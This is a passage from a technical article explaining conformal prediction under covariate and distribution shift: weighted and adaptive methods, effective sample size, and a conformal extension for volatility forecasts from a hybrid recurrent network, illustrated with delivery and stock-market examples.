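If only the inputs have changed, the firm can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the likelihood ratio w(x), which is the density of x among new inputs divided by its density among calibration inputs. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the weight

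pᵢ(x) = w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

The remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, belongs to the new case, whose error is unknown and counts as infinite. Q(x) is the smallest calibration error at which the weights of all errors up to that size total at least 1 − α. If all the w values are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

The weights replace the equal probabilities in the rank argument. If we know the n + 1 cases but not which one is new, the new one is more likely to be a case whose input is common in the new population. The formula gives the exact probability that each case is the new one.

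When the share of mountain deliveries rises from 20% to 60%, w is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a mountain address and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a city address. With a large calibration set, the weighted 90% interval is about ±19.4 minutes. It covers nearly all city deliveries and 83% of mountain ones, or 90% overall. Weighting restores marginal coverage for the new population but doesn't guarantee 90% coverage within each group.

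Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(Σw(xᵢ))²/Σw(xᵢ)².

The effective sample size is the squared sum of the calibration weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 800 city and 200 mountain cases, it is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, so the 1,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 500 unweighted ones. The 90% interval is infinite if the new input's weight, w(x), is more than a tenth of the total weight, including its own. Here, that happens when w(x) exceeds 111.

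The guarantee requires that the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, that every kind of new input can also occur in the calibration data, and that w is known up to a constant factor. In practice, the firm has to estimate w. It can do this without any new outcomes by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives a probability p̂(x) that x is new, the estimated weight is p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)).

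Tibshirani and colleagues tested this with linear regression on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test cases, which lowered the coverage of 90% intervals from 90.2% to 82.2%. Using the known weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more between random splits than without the shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

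This guarantee is marginal, so a particular calibration set can still give low coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) criticises earlier bounds on that risk because they depend on the largest likelihood ratio. In its example, the ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere. The earlier bounds are then as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller, but by the formula above, the effective sample size falls by less than a quarter.

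Lawal and colleagues applied estimated weights to conformalized quantile regression. Under the moderate shift, the finite intervals covered 95% of outcomes, but many intervals were infinite when the effective sample size was small. On the yacht data, where the effective sample size was 7, 76% of intervals were infinite. Infinite intervals were slightly more common with the true weights, so errors in the estimated weights did not cause them.

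Under the hard shift, 98% of intervals on the extrapolation data sets were infinite. Infinite intervals are reasonable when the calibration data contain no comparable cases, but they are not a complete safeguard. On the concrete data, the 3% of intervals that were finite covered only 67% of outcomes.

### Adjusting the level after each hit or miss

A firm that learns each outcome soon after its prediction can correct its intervals as it goes, without knowing what has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value αₜ that they update after every case:

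αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from a short calculation. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss. If it rises above one, the interval is empty and must miss. As a result, αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the first T updates gives

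αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses), with t = T.

Because the left-hand side is bounded, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT).

This holds for any sequence of data, however the distribution changes. With the settings above and α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 181/T. It allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 deliveries and one point after about 18,000.

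Suppose the courier's errors double and the courier keeps its old calibration set. Coverage drops to 59% and takes roughly 85 deliveries to climb back to 80%. Restoring 90% coverage requires αₜ = 0.001, but a single miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, so the method will often push αₜ below zero and issue a series of infinite intervals. A smaller step would reduce the overshoot but slow the adjustment. Replacing old errors in the calibration set with recent ones would help more.

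Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on volatility forecasts for 12 stocks, using a classical model and calibrating on the latest 1,250 trading days. They highlight four stocks, chosen because the fixed-level method clearly failed on them. For these four, the adaptive method's coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected from chance, even for Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 crisis.

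Long-run coverage is a weak guarantee. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that a method can meet the target exactly with intervals that are always either empty or infinite. For a 90% target, it could repeat a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one empty one. Coverage can also be poor for a month if other months make up for it, or poor in the villages if it is high enough in the city.

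Stronger guarantees need further assumptions or a different algorithm. Gibbs and Candès also proved a bound on coverage over shorter periods. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), that bound relies on three unrealistic assumptions: the amount of shift is known, the data come from a hidden Markov model, and the prediction model is never refitted. The paper derives a similar bound without these assumptions.

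Liang and colleagues assume independent cases whose distribution can change. Their algorithm recalibrates when recent coverage moves too far from the target. If the distribution changes abruptly N times in T cases, the average gap between actual and nominal coverage is at most of order √((N + 1)/T), ignoring logarithms. But the detection threshold in their proof is very high. For a check that starts at the 1,000th delivery, triggering recalibration would take about 5,900 deliveries even if every interval missed.

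### Volatility forecasts from a hybrid network

Financial series combine dependence with changing behaviour. Parrella and Wu, in their November 2026 paper, forecast realized volatility, the standard deviation of daily returns over the next 5 or 20 trading days. Their hybrid model feeds estimates from classical volatility models into a recurrent network, which predicts each day's standard deviation. In one version, an autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model predicts the mean return. The interval comes from simulation:

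1. Fit the model once to the observed returns.
2. Draw a random error, multiply it by the predicted standard deviation and add the predicted mean to get the next day's return.
3. Treat that return as observed and repeat until the end of the horizon, then calculate the path's volatility.
4. Simulate 2,000 paths and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of their volatilities.

All 2,000 paths use the same fitted model, so their spread doesn't include the error in estimating that model. Suppose returns over the next five days are normal with a true standard deviation of 1%, but the fitted model estimates 0.8%. The simulated returns then vary too little, and the 95% interval covers only 86% of realized volatilities. If the model estimates 1.2%, coverage is 95%. A method that makes these two errors equally often has an average coverage of about 90%, and simulating more paths would not change that.

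Parrella and Wu try two remedies. One is to draw the random errors from the model's fat-tailed residuals instead of a normal distribution. The other, the conformal extension, checks how far past outcomes fell outside intervals built in the same way. If a past interval ran from L to U and the realized volatility was V, its score is

S = max{L − V, V − U, 0}/(U − L).

The new interval is extended at each end by its original width times the 95% quantile of these scores. For example, if that quantile is 0.15, an interval from 0.6% to 1.6% becomes 0.45% to 1.75%. The scores are never negative, so this adjustment can't narrow an interval.

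Parrella and Wu simulated 500 series from each of two processes with fat-tailed errors. The volatility coefficients are fixed in one process and drift over time in the other. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals from the ARMA version at the five-day horizon.

| Interval | Fixed, 250 days | Fixed, 500 days | Drifting, 250 days | Drifting, 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 0.884 | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.864 |
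| Empirical residuals | 0.914 | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.890 |
| Normal errors, conformal extension | 0.922 | 0.946 | 0.916 | 0.900 |
| Empirical residuals, conformal extension | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.924 | 0.908 |

With fixed coefficients and 250 days, the two remedies together raise coverage from 0.884 to 0.930 and lengthen the intervals by 20%. With 500 days, coverage almost reaches the target, as expected if estimation error causes much of the shortfall. With drifting coefficients, doubling the data does not improve coverage. Coverage appears to decline, but each figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the decline could be due to chance.

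The conformal extension has no exact guarantee because its scores are not exchangeable. Five-day windows that start one day apart share four days of returns, so neighbouring scores are strongly dependent. The model has also been fitted to the outcomes it is scored on, which tends to make the scores too small. With 250 observations there are 46 scores, but they come from 50 days, which contain only ten non-overlapping five-day windows. Even ten exchangeable scores would be too few, since a finite 95% conformal interval requires at least 19.

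Parrella and Wu suggest using only non-overlapping windows, which would weaken the dependence. They expect coverage to approach the nominal level in long series if the scores are stationary, but leave the proof to future work.

They also tested the methods on four US stock indices from 2020 to 2025, with two training lengths and two horizons. With both remedies, the ARMA version's intervals covered 88.6% of outcomes on average and 78.7% in the worst of the 16 combinations. A version that estimates the mean return with a simple rolling average covered 92.5% on average and 89.8% at worst, but its intervals were about 48% longer.

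Parrella and Wu attribute part of the remaining undercoverage to estimation variability and propose pertinent intervals, which would account for more of the estimation error. However, the simulated series used for retraining would come from the fitted model. A model fitted to a calm market would generate calm series, so its intervals could still be far too narrow for a crash like that of March 2020.
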